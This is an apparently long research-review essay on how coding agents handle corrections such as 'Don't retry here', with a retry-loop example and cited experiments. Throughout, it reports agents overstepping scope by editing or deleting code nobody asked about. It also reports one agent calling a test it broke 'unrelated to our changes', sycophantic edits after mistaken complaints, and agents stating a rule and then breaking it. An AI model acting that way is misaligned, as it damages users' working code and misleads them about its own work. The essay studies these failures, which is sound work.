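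As Dokme and Heck warn, the drop doesn't show that the models went back to the old value. They masked only the original mentions, and later turns could repeat the new value. If the assistant has replied "Here are some Chinese restaurants", the model can take the value from that reply instead of the user's words. That could be why the largest drop comes within a single turn. The table also covers fewer cases in its later columns (727 at the change, 334 four turns later), so it doesn't track one fixed set of dialogues.

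Dokme and Heck describe the process as append, select and deploy. The context only grows, so a new value is added without erasing the old one. The model must then select the value that currently applies and deploy it by putting it in the query. Deployment can fail even when selection would have succeeded. In many of the queries where Qwen 7B left out something the user wanted, its internal activity showed that the item was relevant, and the model didn't prefer a wrong value for it. When the researchers supplied only the name of the missing field, such as "food", Qwen 7B filled in the right value in 93% of these cases. Llama 8B did so in 49%.

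A model can use an outdated value because the earlier mention of it is still in the context. When Qwen 7B and Llama 8B put an outdated value into a query, masking its original mention fixed 61% and 39% of the errors, respectively, compared with 7% to 11% for masking unrelated text.

An agent that corrects load_prices() goes through the same steps. It has to select the objection over the old loop and then make the edit. If it agrees to remove the loop but leaves it in, deployment has failed. If it writes a new loop into load_prices() an hour later, it has probably selected the old pattern instead.

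Repeating an old value can make a model use it again. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-7B could give the current value of something a user had changed. When an outdated value was repeated close to the question, the model gave an outdated answer in 75.5% to 94.5% of the dialogues. Some of these answers were reasonable, since a repeated preference can sound like a renewed one. Explicitly labeling the repeated value as historical reduced the rate to 25.5%.

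This matters for coding agents because they keep rereading old code. Whenever an agent opens a file, the contents enter the context after the user's last message. The agent's previous answer is also nearby in the context. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that models' final answers in long conversations were mostly very similar to the previous answer, whether the conversation up to then had been of high or low quality.

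### What recency explains in the load_prices() example

Recency can help explain the size of the agent's reaction. When the agent starts to edit, "Don't retry here, let the error through" is the newest text in the context, so its advantage over the original request and any project note about the unreliable server is greatest then. Recency may add to the overweighting of contrary advice that Kumaran and colleagues measured, but it can't be the whole cause, because agreeing advice in the same position got about the right weight.

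The timing also fits if the agent deletes the loop at once and relapses later. By then the user's feedback has probably lost most of the advantage it had as the latest message, while the old loop and the original request are still in the context. The agent's corrected code is there too and should make a relapse less likely, unless the agent has since read several other functions that retry.

But recency doesn't explain why load_rates(), load_holidays() and send_report() lost their loops. A late position adds weight to the whole correction, including the word "here", which should limit the agent's edits to load_prices(). The agent also reads load_rates() before editing it, so a working retry loop appears later in the context than the correction. At most, recency weakens an older instruction that would have protected the other functions, such as an opening request to handle network failures.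 If recency did cause the agent to remove the other loops, functions edited right after the correction should lose theirs more often than functions the agent first opens twenty turns later. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

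## What a correction leaves behind

A correction such as "Don't retry here" changes none of the model's weights, so the model has to infer what it means from the text again each time it writes another function. It might infer a fact about load_prices(), or how this user likes errors handled. Theories of learning in context try to explain what a model infers from such text and how firmly it holds to that inference.

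### Learning in context as inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed the best-known theory. A model that predicts text has to work out what kind of text it is reading, because a biography continues differently from a price list. They call this hidden property a concept. In the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", both examples share a concept in which a name leads to a nationality, and a model that has inferred it answers "Polish". In symbols,

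p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts. Each example multiplies the odds between two concepts by some factor, so the wrong concepts lose out exponentially fast as examples accumulate. Xie and colleagues proved this for an artificial kind of text, provided the concepts differ enough, and small networks trained on such text behaved as predicted. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) still builds on the same idea.

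For a coding agent, one concept might be "a project whose owner wants errors to surface immediately". The correction "Don't retry here" makes that concept more likely. If the theory holds, the shift should be smaller when the context already contains more evidence for other concepts, such as a long history of accepted retry loops.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the theory with data whose order carries no information. A Bayesian observer who has seen fifty tosses of a coin gives toss 51 and toss 100 the same chance of heads. Imagining the tosses in between doesn't change that chance on average, because imagined tosses add no information about the coin. The researchers had six models, up to GPT-4, continue such sequences and checked whether the average drifted. Most models passed when they added 25 tosses to the fifty, but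 drift was more common when they added 100. In a test with bell-curve data, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

Falck and colleagues concluded that learning in context is not Bayesian. They also note that a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long output, so drift after 100 tosses is weaker evidence about any single update. The failure is still relevant to coding agents because much of an agent's context is text the agent wrote, which contains no new information about what the user wants.

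Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found more support for the theory in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They showed small open models 100 tosses of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time in the first half and 25% in the second. The models' predictions changed much as a Bayesian observer's would, except that the models gave older tosses less weight. The predictions were best described by multiplying the running counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new toss. With this discount, all the tosses a model has seen carry a combined weight of at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) new tosses.

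The fitted values of γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. For Llama 3.1 8B, γ was 0.88, which gives the whole history the weight of about eight tosses. For the version of that model trained to follow instructions, it was 0.47, or about two tosses. Instruction training also lowered γ in Gemma 2 2B but raised it in Mistral 7B, so its effect varies by model. Discounting older tosses is sensible when a coin really does change halfway through, so these values don't prove a defect.

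A model may infer a concept without using it. In another part of their study, Samanta and colleagues showed seven open models film ratings from one of four types of viewer and asked how that viewer would rate one more film. The larger models identified the viewer's type more accurately, but they did not reliably predict the rating better.

### The same answer with different evidence behind it

A prediction alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. The rule for coin tosses used earlier puts the chance of heads at (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses. By this rule, a Bayesian observer who has seen one head in two tosses and another who has seen twenty in forty both put the chance at 0.5. After one more head, the first observer's estimate rises to 3/5, or 0.60, and the second's to 22/43, or 0.51.

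Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief. Its evidence weight is the number of new observations that the belief is worth. To measure it, they gave a model some old evidence about a coin, added new tosses and fitted the model's new prediction to the formula

p = c + aπ + Sκ

Here π is the share of heads in the old evidence and κ the share of heads in the new tosses. The slope a is how much the prediction still depends on the old evidence, S is how much it depends on the new tosses, and c is a constant. If m is the number of new tosses, the weight is

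w = m·a/S

For a Bayesian observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82, or 0.78, and S is 16/82, or 0.20. The weight is exactly 64, the number of old tosses. A model with a = 0.50 and S = 0.35 would have a weight of about 23, so its 64 old tosses would influence it about as much as 23 would influence a Bayesian observer.

Li and colleagues tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each model got the 64 tosses either as a record, with every outcome written out, or as a summary that stated the number of heads and tails. The two forms contain the same evidence. The models then answered one of two questions, how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses or how likely heads was on the next toss, which should also make no difference. These are the weights for four of the models:

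| Model | Expected heads: record | Expected heads: summary | Next toss: record | Next toss: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, the 64 tosses had the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when presented as a record and 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest did.

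The researchers also measured the probability a model gave to heads as the next item in the sequence, without asking it for an estimate. Three models gave readable results, and all of them overreacted. Llama 3.1 8B had an S of 0.36, Qwen3-8B 0.71 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.76, compared with 0.20 for a Bayesian observer. When the share of heads in the sixteen new tosses rises from 25% to 75%, the observer's prediction rises by 10 percentage points, while the models' predictions rose by 18 to 38.

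That result depended on layout. The new tosses were on their own line, under a heading that labeled them as new observations. When the researchers put the same sixteen outcomes at the end of the old line, the slopes fell to 0.00, 0.08 and 0.18. A user's correction also arrives as a separate message, which may add to its effect, though nobody has tested this with code.

Most of the error disappeared when three of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. In nearly all cases, they stated the old counts, added the new ones and calculated from the total. The 64 tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. The models relied on their written counts even when these were wrong. A miscount by Qwen3.8-27B changed the result in 183 cases, and its answer matched the wrong count in 179 of them.

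### An answer held without its evidence

Li and colleagues propose that these models don't keep track of how much evidence supports a belief. Instead, a model makes a new estimate each time it answers, and the strength of the belief depends on what it picks up from the text it attends to. This would explain why the form of the evidence and the wording of the question matter so much. For example, a model answering directly can use the proportion of heads given in a summary and ignore the number of tosses.

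Two further experiments support the proposal. In one, the researchers let Llama 3.1 8B process all 64 tosses, then hid the first 48 from everything that followed. The last 16 had been processed with the first 48 in view, so a stored count could have survived, but the belief kept only 29% of its weight.

In the other experiment, they changed the model's internal activity directly, so that it predicted heads as if it had read a different record. Sixteen new tosses removed nearly all of this planted belief in Llama 3.1 8B and most of it in Qwen3-8B. An equally long neutral passage about a library left it in place. But Qwen3.8-27B kept the planted belief about as well as a natural one. Most of that model's layers carry a running internal state forward instead of looking back at earlier text, so the account may not apply to every model design.

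It may not fit the strongest commercial models either. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off, gave a record and a summary weights of 58 to 64, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both 66. Claude may have counted, because its reasoning can't be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave a record a weight of 67 to 72 but a summary only 39 to 49. The models people use for coding are closer to these three than to Llama 3.1 8B.

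### One correction against a long record

Applying the coin results to code is an inference. Suppose the user has accepted the agent's first twenty retry loops in this project but objects to the next one, in load_prices(). If each loop counts as one toss and an objection as heads, the chance that the user would object to another loop is (0 + 1 + 1)/(20 + 1 + 2), or about 9%. In the continuation test, Qwen3-8B gave a record a weight of only 3 to 7 tosses, however long it was. If the agent gave the twenty accepted loops a weight of five tosses, its estimate would be 2/8, or 25%, nearly three times as high for the same history.

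An agent of this kind could describe the project's habits correctly just before the correction and still abandon them too easily afterwards. Its description would show what it believed but not how strongly. Even lengthy reasoning about why retries are bad should not help unless the agent also reviews the accepted loops, much as the models in the coin test wrote out the counts.

The comparison counts silence as acceptance, but the user may never have read the twenty loops, and in that case 9% is too low. It also treats the correction as only an observation, although a correction also tells the agent what to do. In one condition, Li and colleagues used a prompt that told the model to assume a certain probability of heads. No model they tested in this condition revised that probability after sixteen new tosses when asked for the expected number of heads, but four of the six models they ran locally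 did when asked about the next toss. If an agent treats "Don't retry here" as an instruction of this kind, the accepted loops barely count against it, however many there are. That is right for load_prices(), but the loops should count for load_rates(), because the instruction doesn't cover it.

In long sessions, harnesses often replace old conversation with a summary. A note such as "user prefers errors to pass through" keeps the correction but omits that it came from one remark about one function. Li and colleagues warn that conclusions drawn from a summary don't change with new evidence as those drawn from the full record would, and that the error can go in either direction, so no fixed adjustment corrects it.

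### Corrections that come undone

Agents can also undo a completed fix later in the same task. *SecondChance* (2026) tested whether agents recover from errors in several tool-use benchmarks. In one benchmark, agents working with a plan corrected the error in 84 runs and later undid the correction in 13 of them. Open models made ten of those 13 reversals, all following actions that the user hadn't requested, and nine of the ten runs ended with the error back in place. Unrequested changes usually cause problems by adding things the user didn't want, but here they also undid the fix. In two other benchmarks, agents undid 4 of 58 corrections and 1 of 26.

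The effect of a fix on later attempts is weaker still. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) took 185 mistakes that agents had made in three benchmarks and gave the agents the same tasks three more times. When the ordinary agent succeeded on the first of these attempts, it succeeded again on the second in 52.4% of cases and on all three in 42.9%. For an agent that wrote itself a lesson after repairing the mistake, the figures were 76.9% and 67.3%. The ordinary agent was only retrying, so many of its repairs were probably luck and it had little to forget. But even with lessons, about a third of the repairs did not hold through all three attempts, although the task was identical each time.

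### From one task to the next

Users correct an agent's habits, such as leaving debug files behind or adding dependencies, as well as single mistakes. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that lose a project's conventions between sessions and repeat known mistakes. The simplest explanation is that the correction is no longer in the context. Zhou and colleagues tested whether putting it back is enough to fix the problem.

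They started from 32 transcripts of one developer's work with coding agents, each about a million tokens long. In these they found 142 cases where the agent's behaviour conflicted with something the user had asked for in a correction. They set aside 19 as test tasks, with 29 checks on matters such as cleanup, workflow and style, and removed the relevant preference from each task's prompt. They built the stores of past corrections from the other 123 cases. Six models then did the tasks under five conditions:

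| What the agent had | Checks satisfied |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, an off-the-shelf memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task, as plain text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules, as plain text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with a stated scope, checked during the work | 70.1% |

The agents satisfied nearly a third of the checks without any rules. Putting all the rules in the context added 23.4 percentage points, about a third of the gap to a perfect score. Scoped and checked rules closed a little more than half of that gap. Narrowing the list to the relevant rules made almost no difference, so having too many rules to read wasn't why the agents failed.

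When agents failed, some had acknowledged the correction, or even repeated the rule in their plans, before delivering work that broke it. Others recognised the preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task. Zhou and colleagues call this the access–compliance gap, the difference between having a correction available and following it.

The percentages don't generalise far. They come from one person's preferences, and the researchers chose preferences that had repeatedly caused trouble, so they were testing agent habits that are hard to change. The last condition also changed two things at once. It made the rules more explicit and added a checker that compared the work with them.

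A later experiment separated the two. Simulated users corrected agents during a set of learning tasks, and the researchers then froze the stored rules and tested the agents on new tasks. On ClawArena, a benchmark of changing work environments, GPT-5.6 Luna broke at least one applicable preference in 54.6% of rounds with all the rules as text, 49.8% with only the relevant ones, and 34.7% with checks and requests for revision. Claude Haiku 4.5 also improved, from 84.7% with relevant rules to 68.8% with checks. In the travel-planning tasks of a second benchmark, plain text did nearly as well as the full system. Checks may therefore matter most in work that gives an agent more chances to overlook a rule.

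### How TellOnce decides what a correction covers

TellOnce, the tool that Zhou and colleagues built, must determine the scope of a correction before reusing it. It first checks the user's message alone for any sign of a lasting requirement. If it finds one, it reads the recent conversation to work out what words such as "this" refer to. It then lists what the user rejected, what the user still accepts and what general behaviour might follow, with exact quotations from the message. Next, it compares this interpretation with the user's words and its existing rules. If a reference is still unclear, the tool searches the session once more, and if that fails, it stores nothing.

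In the paper's examples, whether an instruction lasts depends on small differences in wording. "Refactor this file" is a task, and "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" is a limit on that task, so neither becomes a rule. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for the project, even if the user says it only once. Similarly, "be detailed this time" does not change a stored preference for short answers, while "from now on, be more detailed" replaces it.

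By these criteria, "Don't retry here" would probably leave no lasting rule, because "here" most naturally refers to the function under discussion. "In this project, let network errors through" would leave one. The user may have meant the second and typed the first, in which case the tool would fail to save a rule it should have saved. This tradeoff is deliberate, because a missing rule means the user has to repeat one remark, while a rule that is too broad affects every later task it wrongly covers.

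Each rule that gets an automatic check must also pass a trial in which another model call labels examples of compliance, violation and cases where the rule doesn't apply. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to keep comments that explain why a workaround is needed, and a comment in one file gives the reason the code retries once, which is that an old proxy closes idle connections. Rewording the comment complies with the rule, removing the explanation while keeping the retry violates it, and the rule doesn't apply to edits in a different project. If the checker can't see the original comment, it must return "unknown".

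### A strong reaction now and weak compliance later

These results seem to conflict with the earlier evidence of overreaction, but both can be true of the same agent. A user would see such an agent delete too much today and make the old mistake again next week. In the two-turn latitude experiment, one piece of contrary advice moved a model's confidence more than twice as far as it should have. In the tests of later tasks, a model that had the user's rule in its context still broke it almost half the time. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared directly, because the first concerns a factual answer and the second concerns working habits that training may have made strong.

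One possible explanation is the proposal that models rebuild their beliefs from the text. Just after a correction, the objection is the newest text and bears directly on the next edit. In a later task, the stored rule is one line in a list, and most of what the model reads is the task and the surrounding code. Nothing in between has turned the correction into a lasting habit. Written counts in the coin test and checks in TellOnce may both work because they put the relevant information into the context just before the model has to use it. The checks could also help by giving the agent more attempts, since TellOnce allows up to three requests for revision.

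Another result from the coin experiments fits the behavior of agents that repeated a rule and then broke it. When the prompt gave the frequency of heads, Llama 3.1 8B's stated estimate followed that figure almost exactly, but its predictions of the next outcome hardly changed (a slope of 0.01). When the prompt instead contained a written-out record of 64 tosses, the predictions changed with the record (a slope of 0.74), while the stated estimate hardly did (0.02). A correction resembles the stated figure, and a project full of retry loops resembles the record, so an agent could correctly state the user's preference when asked and still continue the pattern in the code. This too is an inference from coin experiments, and in the newer Qwen3.8-27B both kinds of evidence influenced both the estimates and the predictions.

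We can't judge from the published compliance figures whether the obvious remedy, making stored corrections more forceful, is safe. Zhou and colleagues count a violation when an agent breaks a preference that applies. If an agent follows "no retries" in a project the user never mentioned, that doesn't count as a violation unless the user had stated an exception. Task scores stayed roughly level when the researchers added TellOnce, which suggests that its rules did no great harm to the work. But the scores measure whether the agent completed the task, and it can do that while also removing a retry loop that nobody asked it to touch.

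## How a remark about one place becomes a change in many

The user wrote "Don't retry here, let the error through", and the agent removed retry loops from four functions. A proportionate agent would first have worked out which code the remark covers, whether it also applies to code not yet written, and what has to stay as it is. The sentence leaves all of this open. It fits at least five readings, and each would be right in some project:

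| Reading of the remark | What the agent should change | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| This loop is unwanted | load_prices() | The program that calls load_prices() already retries |
| Calls to this server shouldn't retry | load_prices() and load_rates(), if both use the server | The server blocks clients that send too many requests |
| Failed downloads should be visible | load_prices(), load_rates() and load_holidays() | All three feed a screen that can show errors |
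| Nothing in the project should retry | All four functions | A project note says errors must surface at once |
| New code shouldn't retry | load_prices() and any function written later | The user plans to clean up the old code separately |

Much of the evidence for how to read the remark is in the project's files, so an agent can often rule out some readings by checking what calls load_prices() before it edits anything.

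Some edits outside the criticised lines are warranted however the agent interprets the feedback. If no other code in the file uses Python's time module, removing the loop leaves an unused import, and the agent should delete that too. If a test expects three attempts, the agent should update the test. A line that logs each failure is harder to judge, because it was part of the loop but somebody may rely on the log.

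The agent also has to decide how sure it must be before it touches the other functions. Let p be the probability that the user wants a particular loop gone, w the cost of removing a loop they wanted, and m the cost of leaving one they didn't. Removing the loop is the better choice only if

p > w/(w + m).

If the agent leaves an unwanted loop in send_report(), the user has to send one more message, but a wrongly deleted loop may go unnoticed until a report fails to arrive. If a wrong deletion is nine times as bad, the agent should delete the loop only when it is more than 90% sure the user wants it gone. In the earlier example, the word "here" left only a 25% chance that the user wanted all the loops gone. An agent can therefore go too far by overestimating how much the user wants changed, or by judging that correctly and underestimating the harm of a wrong deletion.

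Models seem to differ in how broadly they apply an instruction. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to add files, abstractions and flexibility that nobody requested. It suggests telling them that a bug fix doesn't require cleaning up the surrounding code. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes nearly the opposite tendency in a later model, which "does not silently generalize an instruction from one item to another". It advises developers to say when they want an instruction applied broadly. If that description is accurate, Claude Sonnet 5 would leave load_rates() alone, and a user who wanted all four loops gone would have to ask. Both guides are the vendor's own descriptions and include no measurements.

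Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured how much agents depend on being told what they may do. They gave agents harmless tasks in which it was possible to do too much, such as deleting unrelated files or rewriting configuration the user hadn't mentioned. Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, but it overstepped in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the researchers removed only that statement. They conclude that an agent given an explicit boundary follows the wording and stops inferring the boundary for itself. The word "here" also states a scope, but it doesn't name a function or file. None of these tasks involved a correction, so the results show only that agents can misjudge scope without one.

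### Over-editing before anyone has complained

Over-editing means changing more code than a correct fix requires. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) tested for it on tasks where they knew the minimal fix in advance. They put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short, working Python functions, for example by changing < to <= or making a loop run once too often. They kept a task only if the function then failed its tests. The minimal fix undoes the inserted bugs, and in half the tasks it changes a single token.

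Let C be the broken code, G the minimal fix and M the model's fix. The distance d between two versions is the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The excess edit distance is

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C).

Suppose the broken function has 100 tokens and the minimal fix replaces one of them, so d(G, C) is 0.01. A model makes that fix and also adds 25 tokens of input checks. It has made 26 changes, and its version has 125 tokens, so d(M, C) is 26/125, or 0.208. The excess is 0.198, close to the average of 0.195 that Zhu and colleagues found across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, counting only fixes that passed the tests.

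The models varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 4.7 had an excess of about 0.07 and GPT-5.5 about 0.30. In one task with a one-line bug, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 that checked the input, converted data types and resampled curves. The result passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

A large excess usually means unnecessary work, though not always. An annotator checked 100 correct fixes with a high excess and found unnecessary edits in 79, legitimate alternative fixes in 17, and four unclear cases. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label 530 correct fixes with an excess of at least 0.5. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the task from scratch instead of patching the existing code, and 35% changed the function's outputs or side effects. Changes to outputs or side effects are the most dangerous for a user, because other code may depend on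 the old behaviour and the tests didn't catch the difference.

The standard prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function." In a second version, the researchers added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". This reduced the excess in all 50 settings, from an average of 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of correct fixes rose by 2.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, the excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159. The models were evidently able to make smaller edits but took the standard prompt as a call for more robust code. The word "complete", which was in both prompts, may have encouraged that reading.

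Someone correcting an agent could add a similar clause, such as "and leave everything else as it is". Zhu and colleagues didn't test that, and their functions averaged only about ten lines, so the benefit may be smaller in a real project.

### Reasoning, size and training

More reasoning did not reliably make edits smaller. With the standard prompt, it slightly reduced excess editing in most of the models that Zhu and colleagues compared, but marginally increased it in Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's excess editing hardly changed, but its fixes added more branches and nesting. When the prompt asked models to preserve existing code, reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3 but not DeepSeek V3.2.

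Larger models fixed more bugs but did not consistently make smaller edits. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 in the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 in the 32-billion-parameter model. The smallest models are hard to compare with the others because they produced few correct fixes to measure.

The researchers then tried to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make more restrained edits. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, in this case the minimal fixes. The trained model repaired 93.2% of bugs of the kinds it had trained on but only 45.8% of bugs of new kinds. Its score on a general coding test fell from 32.6% to 17.7%.

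In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and training strengthens those that score well. A fix that failed the tests scored −0.2, and a fix that passed scored

r = 0.1 − E.

A correct fix with an excess above 0.3 therefore scored worse than a failed one. The model trained this way repaired 78.2% of the new kinds of bugs with an excess of only 0.050, compared with 0.189 when the reward was for correctness alone. Its general coding score held steady at 33.2%. Zhu and colleagues also tested the method on real Java bugs. The small model's average edit shrank from 51.9 to 35.3 tokens, and it fixed almost as many bugs as before, though only about 7% of the total.

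This training taught the model to make small repairs to code containing a known bug, but not to judge how much of the code a correction applies to. A model with a strong preference for small edits might change only load_prices() even when the user had clearly asked it to remove all four loops.

### The baseline in whole projects

Patches in whole projects look less excessive on inspection than their size suggests. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. They split each final patch into blocks, undid one block at a time, and counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

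On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks from real projects, the typical agent changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. But 61% of the edits that the tests didn't require were themselves tests, and another 13% were documentation, which a reviewer may welcome. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' patches. Under a second standard, which also counted a block as needed if it reproduced the developer's behaviour, agents had the larger unneeded share. That standard favours developers by design, so agents and developers probably include similar shares of unneeded code.

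Goel and colleagues ran extra checks on most of the blocks of unneeded code, and 89% of those they checked changed what the program did, for example by raising or hiding an error on some input. A missing retry loop in send_report() would be a change of this kind.

They also cite earlier work in which asking for minimal changes barely helped in whole projects, so the gains Zhu and colleagues got from a single clause may not carry over. Goel and colleagues had models justify every part of their finished patches and drop what they couldn't justify. The models found 35.5% of the unneeded code, but about a third of what they dropped was needed.

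Nanda and colleagues also broke down the rate of unrequested changes at Meta by model, with 6.55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. They didn't separate runs with a correction from runs without one.

### How review comments widen an edit

The experiment closest to a coding correction is in *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), from the AI company Imbue. One agent wrote a fix for a real Python project, a second reviewed it, and a third, the fixer, addressed the comments. In one case, Claude Opus correctly fixed how a web browser read colour values, and the reviewer asked only for more tests. Claude Sonnet, as the fixer, added them but also rewrote the rounding in the colour calculation, which broke an existing test. It noted the failing test and called it "unrelated to our changes".

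Imbue also varied the length of the comments. The full versions included the reviewer's reasoning and ran to more than 6,000 characters, while the short ones kept only a summary of under 1,000. These are the lines of code the fixers changed, over 64 trials on 16 tasks:

| Fixer | Comments | Average | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
| Claude Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |
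| Claude Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Claude Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |

The sample is small. If Imbue divided the trials evenly, each average comes from 16 trials, and one change of 343 lines accounts for nearly half of Sonnet's average of 46. Without the largest change in each of Sonnet's rows, the averages are about 26 lines for full comments and 10 for summaries, so the difference doesn't depend on that one change. The difference between full comments and summaries was slight for Opus.

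In the worst case, the implementer had passed 16 of 17 tests on a change to Ansible, a tool for managing servers. The reviewer then pointed out a memory leak, a typo and some unused code. Given the summary, Sonnet addressed all three in four lines and still passed 16 tests. Given the full comments, it restructured eight files, changed 113 lines and passed only eight tests, failing all nine that covered the requested change.

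Imbue's explanation is that a long analysis gives a weaker model enough material to invent its own approach. That is plausible, but the full comments may also have made the problems seem more serious, or mentioned more places to edit. Detail isn't always harmful, since Lamberti's models did better when a comment quoted the line it concerned. The quoted line shows the model where to make a change, while pages of reasoning about a memory leak may suggest that the whole design is at fault.

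The instruction to the fixer also mattered. The original was to fix the issues the reviewer had identified. Softer versions told the fixer to act only when confident, and some explicitly allowed it to skip issues. All the softer versions reduced Sonnet's excess edits and eliminated its worst regressions, but they had little effect on Opus. A fixer that must resolve every comment may attempt repairs it doesn't understand, and a user who demands a fix may put a coding agent in the same position.

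Recency within a dialogue can't explain these results, because each stage began in a fresh session and the fixer had no earlier conversation for the review to outweigh. The fixer also hadn't written the code under review, so it wasn't reacting to criticism of its own work. The remaining explanation is how the model read the comments and the task.

The experiment doesn't suggest that reviews usually do harm, since the score didn't change in more than 70% of trials. On one task, all four fixers used the review to repair a failing feature. The reviewer criticised eight of the 15 patches that had already passed every test, and only one of those eight got worse.

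### Questions and mistaken complaints

A reviewer's question can widen an edit too. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a task in the astronomy library Astropy that an agent working alone solved with a 24-line patch. In a second run, other agents criticised the plan first, and one of them asked, "what if the user calls read() separately?" The agent added support for that, which nobody had requested, and removed an existing setting. The resulting 32-line patch failed the tests. This is only one case, but it lets us directly compare the same task with and without the remark.

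*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) grades such cases by the rule "A critique is not a work order." If a developer asks why a function is slow, the agent should explain the cause and let the developer decide whether a fix is worthwhile, even if the agent wrote the function. By this rule, "Why does load_prices() retry?" calls for an explanation and no edit. Some developers mean such questions as polite requests, and an agent that only explains will annoy them, but they can ask for the change in their next message.

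Excess is easy to identify when a complaint about working code is mistaken, because any edit is unnecessary. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), ordinary agents made an unnecessary edit after 56% to 80% of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. Rules to keep edits minimal didn't prevent most of these edits. Even a small edit is too much when the code already works, and the agents applied the rules only after reading the complaint.

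Having the agent record what it had tested before the user replied helped more. The rate then fell to between 23% and 50%, and agents could ask the user for a failing example instead of rewriting the code. But rules telling agents to stand firm led one model to leave the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of valid bug reports made while work was still unfinished.

### Later rounds and other kinds of output

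Feedback can also come from tests, and an agent may receive it several times. In *LongCLI-Bench*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 programming tasks that would take an expert more than 16 hours on average. The agents worked in up to three rounds and received the test results from each round as feedback for the next. Regression tests checked whether existing features still worked.

Between the second and third rounds, the share of tasks that passed all their regression tests fell from 95% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 85% to 80% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but rose from 95% to 100% for GPT-5.3-Codex. With 20 tasks, each change is a single task. All three models ended above their single-round averages, which were 78%, 70% and 87% respectively, so the feedback as a whole seems to have prevented more regressions than it caused.

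Feng and colleagues suggest that the last round can widen the scope of an agent's changes. In failed runs, they saw agents forget earlier constraints, which would widen that scope. But pass rates don't measure how much code an agent changed, and a small careless edit could break a regression test as easily as a large one.

A remark can affect a different kind of output as well as different code. The code editor Cursor tells its model to write "HIGH-VERBOSITY code" even when the user has asked it to communicate concisely. *Weird system prompt artefacts*, a blog post by the software company nilenso, suggests that the model had treated a request for short replies as a request for minimal code. The post labels this explanation as conjecture.

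There is some reason to doubt that asking a coding agent for shorter messages also makes its code terser. According to The Decoder's *Prompting GPT 5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*, GPT-5's code in Cursor's early tests was already too terse, sometimes with single-letter variable names, while its status messages were still long. Cursor then set the model's general verbosity to low and separately asked for detailed code. That request may have corrected the existing habit, kept the new setting from affecting the code, or both. If feedback about messages does affect code, a user who calls a reply too long could get shorter variable names in the next function.

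### Counting only what the correction adds

An agent that removes the loop from send_report() after a correction might also have removed it after an ordinary request. Suppose 100 users open their sessions with "Remove the retry loop from load_prices()", and the agent removes other loops too in ten of those sessions. Another 100 users ask for the same edit to correct code the agent has just written, and it removes other loops in 25 sessions. The correction accounts for 15 of those 25 cases, and only those 15 count as overcorrection. The agent would have over-edited in the other ten anyway.

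If an agent edits too widely whatever the user says, training it to make smaller fixes may help. If it does so mainly after criticism, that training could leave the cause in place and make the agent change too little when a correction does apply everywhere. A correction might even reduce excess edits in some models, since a word like "here" draws attention to scope.

Few of the experiments compare edits made after feedback with edits made under the same conditions without it. Zhu and colleagues measured only the baseline, although they did prompt the model to look for faults by asking "What is wrong?" Imbue compared long comments with short ones but had no fixer working without comments. Some of Sonnet's 19 lines after a summary may therefore be ordinary over-editing, and others are tests and repairs that the reviewer requested. Feng and colleagues did not run agents through extra rounds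 without feedback.

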